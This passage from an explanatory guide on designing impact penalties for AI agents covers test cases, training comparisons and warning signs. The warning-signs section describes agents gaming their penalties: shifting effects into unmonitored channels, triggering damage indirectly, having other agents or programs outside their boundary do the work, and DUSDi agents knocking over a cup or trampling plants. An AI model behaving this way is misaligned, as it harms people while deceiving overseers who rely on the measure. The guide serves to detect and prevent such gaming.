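Even a few false alarms may disrupt training. In another of Li and Shi's experiments, a small model was trained on a customer-service task while a copy of the same model judged its actions. The judge caught every violation, and only about 6% of its reports were wrong, but training with its penalties produced no successes. With penalties from an exact rule, the average success rate over three runs was 0.33. The comparison is weak, because the standard deviation was 0.47, which is what one perfect run and two failures would give. Still, about 8% of NeuroTaint's reports were wrong on its own benchmark, so a tracker that works well for an investigator may not be accurate enough for training.

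### Verdicts on the five cases

Next, the designer runs the measure on short scripted scenes with known right answers. The table shows whether each measure penalizes the agent for the effect at the end of the chain (on the vase, whatever lies under the press, or the 1,000 machines). The hybrid rule adds a limited rerun for removed barriers.

| Case | Wanted | Energy or momentum log | One-step influence in bits | Tags | Hybrid rule | Inaction baseline |
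|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pushes a cart into a vase | Yes | Yes | No, the vase is out of reach when the robot pushes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B: presses a button | Yes | Almost nothing, unless the press is inside the boundary | Yes, if the press responds at once | Yes, if the control signal carries tags | Same as the log | Yes |
| C: lifts a barrier | Yes | No | No | Only with a tag on the empty space | Yes | Yes |
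| D: stands by | No | No | Yes, if the robot could have stepped in | No | No | No |
| E: edits one line | Yes | No | No, the job runs later | Yes | No | Yes |

The "wanted" column assumes that nobody has assigned the robot to guard the vase. The verdicts need checking, and so do the amounts, such as the momentum and energy that the vase receives in case A.

The inaction baseline is the only measure in the table that gives the wanted answer in all five cases, but these cases are easy for it because none includes a backup cause or anything random. The designer should add the glass that a cat was about to break and the plant in the wind, which the baseline gets wrong and a trace of contacts gets right. The designer should also add the box in the corner, which a trace of energy or momentum gets wrong.

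No single trace handles all five cases. An agent that works with both objects and software would probably need the hybrid rule for physical effects and tags for data, each with its own weights.

### Comparing trained agents

A measure that passes these checks is ready for training. The designer should train at least four kinds of agent on the same tasks: one with no penalty, one with the production-based penalty, one with a penalty based on an inaction baseline, and one that loses a fixed amount for every action. Comparing the second with the fourth shows whether the production-based penalty does anything more useful than make the agent less active.

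For each agent, the designer records how often it completes the task, its traced impact, and the damage it does. The damage measure must be independent of the trace. The simplest way to ensure this is to inspect the building or the files after each episode, as VeriHarm-Bench does with its hidden tests, and to keep the results out of training. Ideally, someone other than the penalty's designer writes these tests, because a person who forgot about prices when building the ledger may forget about them again when checking for damage.

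Comparing the agents at a single λ would be unfair, since the same value can have little effect under one penalty and keep the agent from doing its task under another. The designer should train each agent at several values and compare damage at equal rates of task success. A penalty is useful if it lowers both traced impact and damage while the agent still does its task. If traced impact falls but damage doesn't, the penalty is measuring the wrong thing or the agent is evading it.

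The result of a single training run can be misleading. In a pilot for their theorem-proving experiments, Li and Shi found that an extra reward for progress made training 2.4 times faster, but the effect reversed when they repeated the identical run. Rare damage also takes many episodes to measure. If an agent breaks nothing in 100 episodes, it could still break something in as many as 3% of episodes, at the 95% confidence level.

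The designer should also test the agent in buildings it has never seen. An agent trained where every barrier is painted tissue paper can safely learn to lift barriers, and would then try to lift them in a building where they are made of steel.

### Signs that the agent is gaming the measure

An agent in training may exploit gaps in its penalty, and experiments with a penalty measured in bits give evidence of this. Colaço Carr and colleagues compared their method with DUSDi, an earlier method that penalizes the mutual information between an agent's choice of skill and the variables that the skill should leave alone. This penalty is zero when no skill affects those variables, but also when every skill affects them in the same way. In the researchers' example, a robot arm can avoid the penalty by knocking over a cup of coffee whichever skill it uses. In the grid-world experiments, the DUSDi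 agents trampled plants and left mud behind.

A designer can look for four warning signs during training:

- *Damage rises while the score falls.* The two should move together, so the designer should plot them throughout training and look closely at episodes with a low score and high damage.
- *Effects move into quantities or channels that the trace doesn't cover.* An agent penalized for moving money may start changing prices. Occasional audits should therefore record more than the penalty uses, such as permissions, settings and messages.
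- *Small triggers replace direct action.* A robot penalized for energy may nudge vases off shelves and let gravity do the rest. The ratio of the energy released to the energy the robot supplied would then rise sharply.
- *Other agents do the work.* The robot may ask a worker to move the cart, or a software agent may start a second program outside its boundary. The designer can count such requests and include the helpers' effects in the damage measure.

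Each sign can also have an innocent explanation. A robot that uses the press more often may have learned that the press is the right tool, and a software agent that asks for help may be following instructions. The damage measure helps tell innocent cases from the others, as long as it covers the whole building and everyone in it.

If the designer changes the penalty's weights and retrains each time they find a problem, then keeps the version that does the least measured damage, the final agent may score well because the tests miss damage it causes. The designer therefore needs a second set of damage tests, and should run it only once, on the agent that is about to be used.
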